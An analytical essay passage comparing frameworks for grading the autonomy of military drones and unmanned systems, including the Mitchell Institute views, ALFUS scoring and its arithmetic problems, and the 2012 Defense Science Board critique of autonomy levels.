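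Most of the project's scientists moved to QinetiQ, a British defence company. A few years later, QinetiQ flew a trial on a related problem, in which a Tornado pilot controlled three simulated drones and a modified BAC One-Eleven airliner that stood in for a combat drone. FlightGlobal reported that, before the trial, QinetiQ had planned a hierarchy of control levels for the whole vehicle, including its sensors, weapons and health-monitoring systems.

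The pilot, Andy Blythe, sent the four aircraft into an area to search for moving targets on the ground. They organised the search and the attack among themselves and sent pictures back to him. He ranked the targets and then authorised the simulated bombing. Blythe said that managing the group was no more demanding than operating a targeting pod, according to FlightGlobal's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial*. QinetiQ's technical leader told The Engineer, in *Flight plan*, that the team most wanted to learn the effect on the pilot's own workload. Blythe's comparison is encouraging, but it is one test pilot's opinion, and test pilots are unusually good at handling new equipment.

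The trial also shows how much an aircraft's abilities can differ from what the pilot permits. On Clough's scale, the four aircraft were at about level 6, because they received a goal as a group and planned together how to reach it. On the PACT scale, the bombing was at level 3, because it required the pilot's authorisation. Both grades are estimates, but they are compatible because Clough's scale measures ability and PACT measures permission.

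American researchers also set levels of autonomy for each task. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes a prototype station for controlling several drones, with a range of levels for each of four operator tasks: allocating work, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons.

### The Mitchell Institute's two views

By 2022 the US Air Force wanted drones that could accompany its fighters and bombers. Penney and colleagues complain that many in the service treated autonomy as "pixie dust" to sprinkle on a hard problem, and they wanted a framework to close the gap in understanding between the service's pilots and engineers. The official classification of drones did not help because it sorts them into five groups by weight, altitude and speed, mostly to suit the rules of civil airspace.

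The "Warfighter View" borrows from the carmakers' scale of driving automation, which sets out what the car does and what the driver must still do at each level. But a car only has to get from one place to another and does not collaborate with other cars, so the "Warfighter View" divides a drone's work into categories that match how combat pilots think. Core covers flying the aircraft ("Aviate") and deciding where it should go ("Navigate"), Mission covers sensors, weapons and tactics, and Teaming covers work with other aircraft. A drone that hunts submarines alone could therefore get a high grade for Mission and a low one for Teaming, which Clough's single scale does not allow.

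Each category has five levels: low automation, partial automation, full automation, semi-autonomy and autonomy. The biggest change is between levels 3 and 4, where most decision-making passes from the person to the machine. For example, a drone may be flying a curve that should bring it out behind an enemy aircraft when the enemy turns towards it. At level 3, the new angle may fall outside the programmed limits, so the drone flies straight on and gives the enemy a chance to attack. At level 4, it can start its turn early or choose another tactic.

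Penney and colleagues give two further differences. Level 3 systems are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, while level 4 systems may respond differently at different times. Level 3 systems also follow a script, while level 4 systems choose the order of their tasks and how to do them. These criteria can conflict. With enough rules, a deterministic drone could cope with a wide range of situations, and an assessor would then have to put it at level 3 for its determinism and at level 4 for its robustness. Conversely, a drone that relies on machine learning may fail badly in conditions unlike its training.

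Level 5, the highest level, differs from level 4 in how the drone deals with surprises, such as losing an engine or meeting a threat it cannot identify. A level 4 drone works through a limited checklist or asks for help. A level 5 drone works out the best response, but a person can still be in the loop, because the drone may then send that response to the human flight lead, the pilot in charge of the formation, for approval or adjustment.

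The "Engineer View" has no levels of its own. Engineers take the level pilots have chosen in each category and break it down into functions, technology and data. To navigate, for example, a drone needs functions such as following waypoints and keeping clear of other aircraft. The technology might include cameras, radar and path-planning software, and the data would include the drone's speed and position and the boundaries of no-fly zones. If pilots ask for too much, engineers can point to the part that would be slow or expensive to build.

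### The missile truck

The worked example is a hypothetical "missile truck", a drone that carries extra weapons for a crewed fighter. Stealthy aircraft must carry their weapons inside the fuselage, which limits how many they can take, so a drone with extra missiles would be valuable even if it did little else.

| Category | Level | At the lower end | At a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | 3 to 5 | Takes off, flies and lands without a remote pilot | Deals with more emergencies |
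| Navigate | 3 to 5 | Holds its place in formation without hitting anything | Flies changing tactics and evades threats |
| Mission | 1 to 3, at a minimum | Fires when told, with the weapon and at the target that the flight lead chose | Uses preset tactics and agreed rules for targeting |
| Teaming | At least 2 | Exchanges data with the flight lead | Anticipates the lead's needs and suggests tactics |

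The simplest acceptable version of the drone would fly itself and leave nearly all the fighting to the human pilot. At Mission level 1 it could not move itself into a better firing position. Engineers would need little more for this category than a data link to carry the launch commands. Mission levels 4 and 5 would need more sensors, more complicated algorithms and much more training data, and the drone might then operate away from the formation.

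Separate grades help a buyer here. If the Air Force asked for an "autonomous" missile truck, a contractor might spend years developing decision-making abilities that pilots did not need. With four grades, the service could accept Mission level 1 now and pay for more later. But because the aircraft is hypothetical, the case illustrates the framework without testing whether it would save time or money.

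Higher levels of autonomy may not always come later. Penney and colleagues suggest that level 4 navigation may be quicker to develop than level 3, because programmers may need longer to write rules for every situation than to train software on examples. If so, a roadmap that plots levels against years, as the Pentagon's did, would show level 4 arriving after level 3 even though it is easier to develop.

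What pilots will permit also affects the grades. The authors expect some pilots to distrust software that can respond differently to the same input, and to prefer a more complex level 3 system for Mission even if it takes longer to build. The drone would then have a low grade because of what pilots were willing to allow. The definition of autonomy, the ability to "self-direct in an adaptive manner", also mixes capability with permission. The authors want it to capture both how well a drone copes with the unexpected and how much work it leaves for the flight lead, but a pilot who insists on approving every move increases their own workload without making the drone less adaptable.

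### Drones beside fighters, and two meanings of "Level 5"

Current writing on these aircraft still uses numbered levels, but not always the same ones. Keirin Joyce of the Australian Defence Force discusses them in *Beyond the Buzzwords*, on an Australian Air Force website. He argues that loose language confuses regulators, industry and the public, and describes most drones now flying as highly automated rather than autonomous. He calls the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an Australian drone designed to accompany crewed aircraft such as the F-35A fighter, "semi-autonomous". It is highly automated in flight and sensing, operates under a human mission commander, and does not make lethal decisions independently.

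Joyce's final level is Level 5, "full autonomy", at which an aircraft determines its flight path, selects its targets and attacks them without human intervention. He takes the level from a 2023 document by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. He writes that moving from Level 4 to Level 5 takes the person out of the decision-making loop entirely.

The Mitchell Institute's level 5 does not require a drone to attack without human approval. Its most autonomous drone may still submit a plan for approval, and Penney and colleagues expect people to consent to any use of weapons. The same drone with the same orders could therefore be at level 5 on the Mitchell scale and below it on Joyce's. This matters if a minister promises never to buy a "Level 5" weapon. On Joyce's definition, the promise would rule out attacks without human approval. On the Mitchell definition, it could rule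 out a drone that diagnoses its own engine failure, yet allow a less sophisticated one that attacks without approval.

Joyce thinks that fully autonomous combat aircraft at a viable cost are probably a challenge for the 2040s. He points out that driverless cars took 43 years to get from a Japanese laboratory in 1977 to a taxi service in Arizona in 2020. The comparison is only suggestive, since an air force can accept risks that a taxi company cannot, but its aircraft must also survive enemy attack. Better software might enable a drone to choose targets, but Joyce also raises legal and ethical objections to letting it do so. The timing of Level 5 therefore depends partly on what governments permit.

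Joyce uses "on the loop" for the Ghost Bat and its American counterparts, and Penney and colleagues use it for the drones they have in mind. The phrase describes the flying well, but if a person has to consent before the drone fires any weapon, that person is in the loop for the weapon, so both phrases can apply to the same drone on the same flight.

Companies and programmes have often described autonomy in words instead of numbered levels. In September 2025 BAE Systems and QinetiQ announced simulated trials in which a Typhoon fighter controlled drones. The trials, supported by the UK Ministry of Defence, were part of Britain's Project Hera, and Janes reported that real-world tests should follow in 2026. BAE Systems said the trials had helped to validate "goal-based autonomy", along with data links and the pilot's controls. The phrase suggests that the pilot sets an objective and the drone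 works out the steps. Clough's scale makes a similar distinction between level 5, where a group receives a plan, and level 6, where it receives a goal. But "goal-based" does not specify which goals the drone may pursue, or whether it must ask before it fires.

In another British trial, a crewed jet took control of a modified Banshee target drone off the north-west coast of Scotland. QinetiQ calls the Banshee an "autonomous jet drone", though it received its orders from the crewed aircraft. The description is consistent with this if "autonomous" refers to how the drone carries out an order, but a reader could easily think it means nobody was in command.

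The American effort also has a common technical template, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which Joyce urges Australia to understand. It prescribes how engineers should build such systems and can help two companies' software work together, but it does not grade a system's autonomy or specify how much authority a pilot should give it. None of these British, Australian and American descriptions provides a common numbered scale for drones that accompany fighters.

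### Able but not allowed, allowed but not able

For the chaff dispenser and the drones in the Tornado trial, what the machine could do did not determine what the pilot permitted. Releasing chaff is a simple job, and the computer could do it without the pilot's approval. Finding targets and sharing out an attack among four aircraft is much harder, yet the drones that did this had to wait for the pilot before they bombed anything.

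A better explanation is the harm a mistake would do. Releasing chaff too early wastes a little material, while stopping to approve it may lose the pilot seconds he needs. A bomb on the wrong target kills people. The chaff contract fits this explanation because the pilot permits less when the supply runs low and each release matters more. The missile-dodging manoeuvre fits too, since a hard turn burns fuel that the damaged jet could not spare. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point when they advise setting levels to limit the risk to each task's goal.

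Some writers would settle the ambiguity by defining autonomy entirely in terms of supervision. A commentary in eVTOL News, a publication about electric aircraft, argues that an operation is autonomous if nobody can step in, however complex the task. If someone can step in, the user chooses at the time whether to supervise, whatever the designers intended. This definition is simple to apply, and it correctly treats a Reaper without a data link as beyond human control. But it also makes that Reaper, circling on a stored pattern, more autonomous than the most sophisticated drone with a working stop button. The definition may help a lawyer work out who could have stopped an attack, but it would be almost no use to an engineer deciding what to build next.

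Ability and permission are related, because a pilot should not let a machine do what it cannot do reliably. But reliability is different from sophistication. A chaff dispenser that works nearly every time can deserve level 5, while a sophisticated target-recognition program that is wrong one time in twenty probably does not. None of the three aircraft frameworks measures error rates. Clough's levels describe the hardest thing an aircraft can do, PACT records what the pilot has agreed to, and the Mitchell levels describe the behaviour pilots want.

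A commander who had both grades for each task could at least see where they differ. If a drone can do more than its orders allow, the commander can relax the orders when necessary, as in the jammer example in the British storyboard. If the orders allow more than the drone can do well, someone has to tighten them before take-off, because afterwards the pilot may be busy, disoriented or out of contact.

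## ALFUS: scoring mission, environment and human independence

ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, is an American framework that scores an unmanned machine separately on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its surroundings and its independence from people. NIST led the work on it from 2003. A drone that searched a collapsed building by itself could get a modest score for its mission and a high one for its surroundings, whereas Clough's framework would place it on a single scale.

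### What buyers and testers asked for

The working group first met at NIST on 18 July 2003. According to NIST's *Meeting Report for the First Federal Agencies Ad Hoc Working Group Meeting* (2003), the group included people from the Pentagon, the Air Force, several Army organisations and the US departments of Commerce, Energy and Transportation. They wanted more autonomy because radio links could not carry enough data to drive vehicles remotely, operators who stayed close to their vehicles were in danger, and some vehicles needed more than one operator. But the government had no agreed way to check a contractor's claim that a vehicle was autonomous.

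Testers asked for benchmarks. The Army wanted definitions for the requirements of Future Combat Systems, a modernisation programme that included the Pentagon's largest planned family of robots. It wanted a first version of the definitions by September.

Participants presented five existing scales but agreed on none. They also disagreed about whether to use numbers. Some preferred named modes of operation because numbers imply that each step is the same size, while others replied that soldiers find numbers easier. They settled on a simple scale up to 10 for commanders and a more detailed one for engineers. Doug Gage of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, suggested a vector, a list of separate scores.

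The group's favourite example in arguing for separate scores was the washing machine. It runs a wash without human help, so a scale that counted only human involvement would rank it above a scout vehicle whose operator occasionally helps it round an obstacle.

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) set out the first full version in December 2007, after 17 workshops. By then the group had narrowed "level of autonomy", which originally covered all three axes, to mean only independence from people, and had renamed the overall result "contextual autonomous capability". A buyer who reads that a robot is at "ALFUS level 6" therefore has to ask whether the seller means its independence from people or the overall result.

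### The three axes

Huang and colleagues define autonomy as a machine's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve the goals it has been given. Each axis has a set of metrics, which are the detailed measurements used to score it.

Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks and decisions, the amount of teamwork, the machine's situational awareness, and the percentage of the mission it can perform without an advance plan. Assessors may break a military mission down into tasks at each level, from a division through brigades, platoons and single vehicles to wheel motors.

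ALFUS measures environmental complexity mainly by the "solution ratio", the number of moves open to the robot divided by the number that are correct. In a flat, empty field every move is correct, so the ratio is 1. If only one move in ten is correct it is 10, and if no move is correct it is infinite. A robot on a bridge may have a ratio of 1 however narrow the bridge is, so Huang and colleagues add a separate grade for clearance. But clearance depends on the robot. A small vehicle can cross a narrow bridge that stops a large one, but may be stopped by a ditch that the large one can cross. The same ground would then have a different complexity score for each vehicle, although a buyer might expect the score to describe only the ground.

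Human independence covers how much of the mission operators spend interacting with the machine, how much of the plan people prepare in advance, the operators' workload, and the level at which they give orders, from assigning a whole mission down to moving a single servo motor. Some members also proposed Sheridan's levels as a metric for this axis, but by 2007 the group had not decided whether to adopt them.

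A summary table gives reference points for each axis, paraphrased here.

| Level | Mission | Environment | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Several teams work together and plan everything in real time | Least room for error, most change and risk | Almost no human interaction |
| 7–9 | A team works together, with much real-time planning | Highly dynamic, complex and hostile | People set strategic goals and interact for 6–35% of the time |
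| 4–6 | One vehicle does a task, with limited real-time planning | Dynamic but simple | People set tactical goals, approve decisions and interact for 36–65% of the time |
| 1–3 | Part of a vehicle does a task | Static and simple | People decide, supply waypoints and interact for 66–95% of the time |
| 0 | The simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

The table does not separate level 7 from level 9, and its criteria can conflict. Suppose a drone flies for ten hours and its operator spends three minutes in total approving strikes. The operator interacts with it for 0.5 per cent of the mission, which points to level 10, but the drone also fits levels 4 to 6 because a person approves its decisions. For most military purposes, whether a person approves the strikes matters far more than how long the operator spends interacting with the drone.

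### From metrics to a score

Assessors first choose which metrics apply and how much weight to give each. They then break the mission into smaller and smaller tasks, score the smallest ones against each metric, and combine the results upwards until the whole mission has a score on each axis. If the machine is still a concept, they can score only the first layer of tasks.

In one of Huang and colleagues' illustrations, a vehicle reconnoitres a route, and one of its subtasks is to move to a standoff position, a place at a safe distance from the enemy. The subtask scores 6 on one mission metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. The illustration combines them as follows:

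(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8

A true weighted average would instead divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. With this formula, a subtask that scores 10 on both metrics would get 11, on a scale that ends at 10. Elsewhere, Huang and colleagues leave open whether the weights should add up to a fixed total. They also say that until someone writes guidelines, assessors should give every task a weight of 1 and every metric a weight of 1, or 0 if it is irrelevant, but their own illustration doesn't follow this rule.

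An average is not always appropriate in any case. If a vehicle perceives its surroundings poorly, it cannot carry out sophisticated tactics, however good its tactical software is. Huang and colleagues would use the lower of the two scores here. In his background slides, Huang, in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, compares three ways to combine mission metrics:

- "Serial" scoring adds all the values and rescales the total to run from 0 to 10. It is simple, but a high total can hide a dangerously slow response.
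- "Parallel" scoring takes the lowest value. It gives the buyer assurance, but makes the machine expensive, because engineers must raise every weak score.
- "Hybrid" scoring sorts the metrics into the four stages of the OODA loop, adds within each stage, and takes the lowest of the four results.

Huang puts a question mark after the hybrid method, and the 2007 framework does not settle on it.

As a last step, assessors may average the three axis scores into a single index, but the ALFUS group generally thought this oversimplified the result, and Huang and colleagues print the index in grey on their diagram. They leave users to define summary levels for their own programmes using the reference table.

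An appendix nevertheless contains a trial method for combining the axes. It converts each axis to a score from 0 to 3 and adds the scores to get the level, with a separate level 10 at the top. A machine with 3 for independence and 0 for both mission and environment would be at level 3, as would a machine with 1 on every axis. This brings back the washing machine problem, which was the reason for having three axes.

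### Two robots, two rankings

In an invented example, robot A scores 8 for mission, 3 for environment and 6 for independence, while robot B scores 4, 8 and 6. Which robot has the higher overall score depends on the weights.

| Weights for mission, environment and independence | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.67 | 6.00 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 6.25 | 5.50 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7.00 | 5.00 |

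B is ahead with equal weights, but A is ahead if the buyer gives the mission twice the weight of each other axis. The robots have the same score for independence, so only the other two weights affect the ranking. A scores 4 points more than B for mission and 5 fewer for environment, so it leads whenever the mission weight is more than 1.25 times the environment weight. A also leads in the last row, where the environment has no weight, so the buyer could choose the winner even if the rules only allowed each axis to be counted or ignored.

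Even with agreed weights, the averages would have no fixed meaning, because the scores are ordinal. An environment at 8 is harder than one at 3, but nobody has shown that it is five units harder, or that a unit of environment is equivalent to a unit of mission. If another committee had numbered the environments differently, giving B's a 6 and A's still a 3, their order would be the same, but with equal weights B's average would fall to 5.33, below A's. Huang and colleagues accept that the steps between levels of independence may also be unequal, and mention a suggestion to space them logarithmically.

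Ranking by lowest score would put B ahead by 4 to 3. This avoids adding scores, but it still assumes that a 3 for environment is worse than a 4 for mission.

A buyer can avoid all of these assumptions by setting a minimum on each axis. If a job needs at least 7 for mission, 3 for environment and 5 for independence, only A qualifies. If it needs at least 4, 7 and 5, only B does. Huang and colleagues suggest using the levels this way. They also hypothesise, without giving data, that the risk to a mission grows with the gap between what it requires and what the machine can do. Minimum scores don't rank the robots if both qualify, but the buyer can then choose on price.

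### What users adopted and what they found hard

At first, other organisations adopted the ALFUS vocabulary more than the scores. ASTM International, a standards body, used ALFUS terms in two standards. A Pentagon guide to the safety of unmanned systems and a Homeland Security programme on search-and-rescue robots also drew on these terms. The lead contractors for Future Combat Systems defined five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. These levels describe only the person's share of the work. In January 2008 the working group joined SAE, an engineering standards organisation, as a committee on performance measures.

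A sample specification in Huang's slides suggests that the detailed metrics may be more useful than the levels. It specifies a 90 per cent success rate, human intervention 20 per cent of the time, operators with six months' training, one operator for each vehicle, and radio dropouts of no more than 20 seconds. A tester could check most of these without converting them into a level.

Scoring with ALFUS proved hard. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching resource, lists what users need but ALFUS does not provide: a standard way to break down a task, a way to test every possible mission, a way to work out how far two metrics measure the same thing, and a tool for turning the metrics into a final level. The scoring scales are not standardised either, so two companies could score the same robot differently. Huang and colleagues had already raised most of these problems. They considered merging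 mission and environment, since a rubble pile is part of the mission for a robot that has to search it, but decided to keep them apart.

In *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments*, Donald, Gavriel and colleagues (2023) tried to apply the three-axis model to real machines. They tested small drones on flying indoors through corridors, doorways and windows, taking off and landing on sloping surfaces, flying a timed figure of eight, and inspecting a room for small visual targets. The study covered seven drones, but not every drone was available for every test.

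They combined the measurements using fuzzy rules, which allow a value to count as partly low and partly medium, so a small change does not move a drone abruptly into another grade. In their final rule table, a drone is "very good" if both mission and environment are high, "medium" if one is high and the other low, and "very bad" if both are low. These labels correspond to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the drone's score is their average, weighted by how strongly each rule applies. Experts can therefore state their judgements in words, but someone still has to choose the rules and the boundaries between low, medium and high.

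The tests found differences that a single flight would have missed. Drone E tied for the best score through doorways and windows but had the worst score in corridors. Donald and colleagues lacked data on human independence and entered the lowest level, full remote control, for every drone. They call the result an autonomy score, but its inputs include crashes, speed and coverage by drones they treated as fully piloted. The score mostly measures how well each drone and its pilot performed together. That is useful before a mission in a tunnel, but it does not show how the drone would perform without the pilot.

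Their overall scores could also mislead a buyer, because the drones did not all have results for the same tests. Drone F had the highest overall score, 0.95, but had results only for take-off and landing. Drone A beat F at both, with perfect scores, but its overall score was 0.85 because it did less well in the endurance and room-inspection tests.

Other researchers concluded that the score should exclude mission and environment. *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (2011) criticises existing methods for needing extensive testing in operation and giving a result for only one mission and one environment. It proposes testing a ground vehicle's components separately instead. In *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (2013), Durst, Gray and Trentini extended the approach to unmanned systems in general and produced a single number. Component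 tests should be cheaper, and their results can be reused, but the number does not show whether the vehicle can cope with mud, smoke or a particular job.

A year later, Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *A framework for predicting the mission-specific performance of autonomous unmanned systems*, observed that the field had not yet adopted a validated, definitive measure of autonomy. They kept autonomy level separate from performance and tried to predict how well a machine at a given level would perform a given set of missions. They then compared their prediction for a target-tracking drone with a field test. Predicting performance is closer to what commanders need, since they usually want to know whether the drone will find the target, which depends only partly on its autonomy level.

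*A-UGV Capabilities* is a later paper by Bostelman and Messina, one of whom was an editor of ALFUS. It recommends levels for ground vehicles under three named categories from an ASTM committee: automatic, automated and autonomous.

### Inferring a level from behaviour

ALFUS assessors need to know the machine's mission, its tasks and how much its operators do. An army that meets an unfamiliar drone has none of this information. It may still want to know whether the drone depends on a remote pilot, because jamming the radio link would stop some drones but barely affect others.

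*A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) reviews an early approach that treats autonomy as a lack of supervision. The fewer commands a machine receives, and the less data it sends back for someone else to interpret, the more autonomous it is. An observer might estimate this from radio traffic. But the method weights all commands equally, so "turn two degrees left" would count as much as "attack the bridge".

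A 2021 method by Meakin compares the number of changes in the machine's surroundings with the number of times a supervisor steps in. If there are 100 changes and 20 interventions, the machine has handled 80 per cent of the changes by itself. The result can serve as a score for human independence on ALFUS. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024), which proposes comparing a machine's actions with a person's, Jason Pittman objects that all such methods depend on test conditions and inside knowledge. In Meakin's case, an outsider may not know how often the supervisor intervened.

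Pittman's own method needs only sensors and the table of human behaviour, which might describe a car's left turn by its speed, duration and angle. The observer's software ignores any action not in the table. Pittman uses the carmakers' five levels but notes that an observer could also convert the result to ALFUS's ten.

The proposal addresses a real military need, but its central assumption, that less human-like behaviour means more autonomy, is doubtful. A remote-controlled drone with a damaged rudder flies unlike any healthy aircraft, so it might be assigned a high level, while a sophisticated drone that learned from human pilots might be assigned a low one. If eight drones swapped places in formation within a second, the software would probably have no human entry to compare this with, and would discard the best evidence that a machine was in control. Pittman acknowledges that the method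 covers only actions with a human equivalent, and warns that an adversary could feed it misleading behaviour. He treats the result as a minimum level, but the damaged drone shows that it could also be too high.

### ALFUS and the cognitive, physical and operational axes

Each of the three ALFUS axes contains elements of the cognitive, physical and operational axes, so the two sets do not correspond one to one.

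| ALFUS axis | Cognitive content | Physical content | Operational content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Planning, decisions, grasp of the situation | Precision of movement | Echelon, rules of engagement, teamwork |
| Environmental complexity | Recognising objects | Terrain, weather, obstacles | Enemy fire and decoys |
| Human independence | Share of planning and deciding | Share of steering and other control | Approval, and the level at which people give orders |

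The closest match is between environmental complexity and the physical axis. A bomb-disposal robot in a ruined building would score high for environment and close to 0 for independence, which agrees with its high physical and low cognitive grades. Mission complexity is the poorest match. A mission score of 7 could mean that a vehicle is planning something difficult by itself or that it is taking a simple part in a large team's operation.

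The biggest gap in ALFUS is its treatment of authority. Rules of engagement count towards mission complexity because they make the machine's decisions harder, and human independence records whether people approve those decisions, but neither score records why that approval is needed. In QinetiQ's trial with four aircraft, the Tornado pilot authorised the simulated bombing. An ALFUS assessor would give the aircraft a lower score for independence, but the score would not show whether they lacked the ability or the permission to attack without approval, or who could change their orders.

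ALFUS also leaves out some systems that the three axes can describe. It defines an unmanned system as a powered physical machine that acts on the physical world, so the planning engine that British soldiers tested in 2021 would not normally qualify. The definition also excludes rockets, artillery and missiles, even guided missiles that find their own way to a target, but it includes unattended munitions, such as those left on the ground.

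## The 2012 US recommendation to abandon levels

Less than five years after the full version of ALFUS came out, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop defining levels of autonomy. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) argues that the debate over levels had wasted time and money and encouraged brittle designs, which fail when conditions change. The Board wanted designers to ask instead which mental tasks people and machines should each do, how that division should vary by rank and mission phase, and what trade-offs it creates for the rest of the system.

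### The task force and its brief

The Board gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense. In March 2010 the Pentagon's acquisition chief asked it to form a task force on autonomy. Without mentioning levels, the official asked which technologies were ready, where the armed forces could use autonomy more aggressively, what staff and training they would need, and what new weaknesses an enemy might exploit.

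Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Draper Laboratory led the group. Its members included academics, retired generals and admirals, and employees of Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. These companies sell unmanned systems, which is a reason to be cautious about the group's call for more autonomy but has little bearing on its criticism of levels.

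The task force concluded that the services underused software that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing, path planning, and return to base after a lost link. It also reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and judged them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". The Board's discussion of levels names Sheridan's work but not Clough's scale or ALFUS, so readers have to work out how well each objection fits each framework.

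### Attention to the computer

The Board mainly objects that levels draw attention to the computer instead of the joint work of computer and operator. If a roadmap uses levels as milestones, engineers concentrate on computer functions. On Clough's scale, for example, an aircraft needs to replan its own route to reach level 4. A contractor can meet that milestone with route-planning software alone, even if the operator has no display showing why the aircraft has turned round. The operator may then override a good route or trust a bad one. According to the Board, designs like this leave gaps that the services have to fill with extra staff.

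This objection fits Clough's scale better than Sheridan and Verplank's. Clough's rows describe the aircraft, while Sheridan and Verplank's describe the person's part at every level, and PACT lists what is left to the pilot. The Board partly accepts this. It regards Sheridan's levels as a vocabulary for describing how person and machine are interacting at a given moment, and says they were misread in later roadmaps. But even Sheridan's scale covers only a little of the joint work. For example, it does not record whether the person approving an action knows enough to judge it.

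### Grades of machine intelligence

The Board also objects that levels imply discrete grades of machine intelligence, each harder to build than the one below. It instead sees a continuum, from humans controlling every decision to humans delegating many functions and supervising at a high level.

Discrete levels are sometimes appropriate. If an operator says nothing, a weapon at Sheridan's level 5 holds its fire while one at level 6 shoots, and placing them on a continuum would not make that difference less abrupt. The objection to levels is stronger when people read the numbers as a measure of intelligence or difficulty. A chaff dispenser can be at PACT's top level and still be a very simple machine, and Penney and colleagues thought that their level 4 navigation might take less time to develop than level 3.

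The Board also thinks that a scale with "fully autonomous" at the top may frighten commanders because it suggests a machine that nobody governs. It says that there are no fully autonomous systems "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers", and that people supervise every system to some degree. But a simple landmine, unlike a soldier on a distant patrol, cannot receive new orders or refuse a bad one, so for some weapons supervision may mean only that somebody set the rules beforehand.

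### Several levels at once

A mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and the division of work between person and computer can differ for each. A surveillance drone may hold its course without help while an operator points the camera and an officer decides which truck to follow. The Board concludes that a system can be at more than one level at any stage of a mission, and that designers cannot build a class of vehicles to operate at one level throughout.

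This objection is valid against a single number for a whole vehicle, but not against a scheme that grades each function separately, as the four-stage model did in 2000. In 2002, PACT gave each task its own level and let the level change in flight. The Board did not consider such schemes in its discussion of levels, although they would answer the objection.

Grading each function separately also has drawbacks. A drone with ten functions and three mission phases would need thirty grades, and even these would leave out how the functions affect one another. Two drones might both navigate by themselves and leave people to interpret the pictures, but one slows its search when the analysts fall behind, while the other keeps sending pictures that nobody has time to look at. They could have identical grades for every function, yet an intelligence unit would much prefer the drone that slows down. This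 supports the Board's complaint about joint work, even against a scheme that grades each function.

### Echelon, mission phase and trade-offs

The Board proposed a "reference framework" to replace levels, and offered it as a starting point for the Pentagon to refine. The framework has three views of the same system.

The echelon view lists the mental work at each rank in the chain of command.

| Echelon | Typical work |
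|---|---|
| Pilot or sensor operator | Steering, pointing sensors, communications, checking the vehicle's condition |
| Section or team leader | Planning and replanning the mission, coordinating several vehicles |
| Mission commander and staff | Understanding the wider situation, planning for it, preparing for contingencies |

A person, a computer or both can do each task. The Board found most existing autonomy at the lowest echelon. At the highest echelon, staff still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software suits this job well. Assigning each aircraft a level would not reveal that gap, because the missing software belongs at headquarters. The echelon view can also include the planning engine that British soldiers tested in 2021, which ALFUS would normally exclude.

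The second view covers the mission phase by phase. Before the main task, software can plan routes, prepare for contingencies, set limits on what the machine may do, and handle take-off. During the mission, it can follow waypoints and check for signs that the plan is out of date. Afterwards, it can sort the data, fly home and land. People and computers may swap roles between phases or when something unexpected happens.

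The third view covers side effects. The Board compares autonomy to a balloon that expands what a system can do and lists five trade-offs that can burst it.

| Trade-off | What designers must balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes brittle |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | The system keeps following a plan that no longer fits |
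| Impact | Central control against distributed control | Coordination takes too many people |
| Perspectives | A close view against a wide one | Data overwhelm people and slow their decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals against long-term ones | Cooperation breaks down |

The categories are not easy to keep apart. One list in the Board's own report swaps the descriptions of impact and perspectives.

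### The Predator example

Chapter 3 of the report illustrates three of these trade-offs with figures from US drone operations, mostly for the Predator. On fitness, the Board says the services first expected to need 20 drone patrols for reconnaissance and finding targets, but later demanded 85, around the clock. This was more than the designers had planned for, and a single patrol commonly needed 170 people. If every patrol needed that many, 85 would take more than 14,000.

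The Board illustrates perspectives with the Predator, which collected so much data that the services needed 30 per cent more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. On responsibility, the Board suggests that 30 per cent of the Predator's operating costs could be reduced if the aircraft took off and landed by itself. It does not show how it calculated these figures.

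The figures show that an aircraft with nobody on board can still need many people. They do not show that more autonomy requires more staff, because remote crews did much of the Predator's flying and commanders had chosen to ask for more patrols. The Board expected well-designed autonomy to reduce the number of staff needed, but it warned against a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing anyone else's work.

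The Board did not always follow its own warning. Two soldiers often operated a small drone, one to fly it and one to watch the video. The Board thought that existing software could replace them with one part-time operator in charge of several drones. That may be right, but the operator would then have to notice which drone needed attention and decide which alerts to believe.

### Whether a buyer can compare two systems

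The Board wanted officials to use the framework when deciding whether to approve a programme. Suppose drone A searches an area efficiently with one operator but cannot revise its plan in flight. Drone B searches more slowly and needs two operators, but changes its plan when the targets move. A buyer using the framework would notice this difference, which a single level might hide, but could not use the framework to determine which drone is better, or by how much.

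The framework has no units of measurement. The Board says designers need a formal measure of brittleness to balance fitness. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), a briefing on the study, also calls for new ways to quantify design trade-offs, resilience and coordination overhead. Without such measures, two assessors could judge the same drone differently, as they could with ALFUS. The framework is therefore better for deciding what to ask a contractor than for ranking the answers. A buyer could still compare drones A and B on simple measurements, such as the number of people per patrol or the time needed to change a plan.

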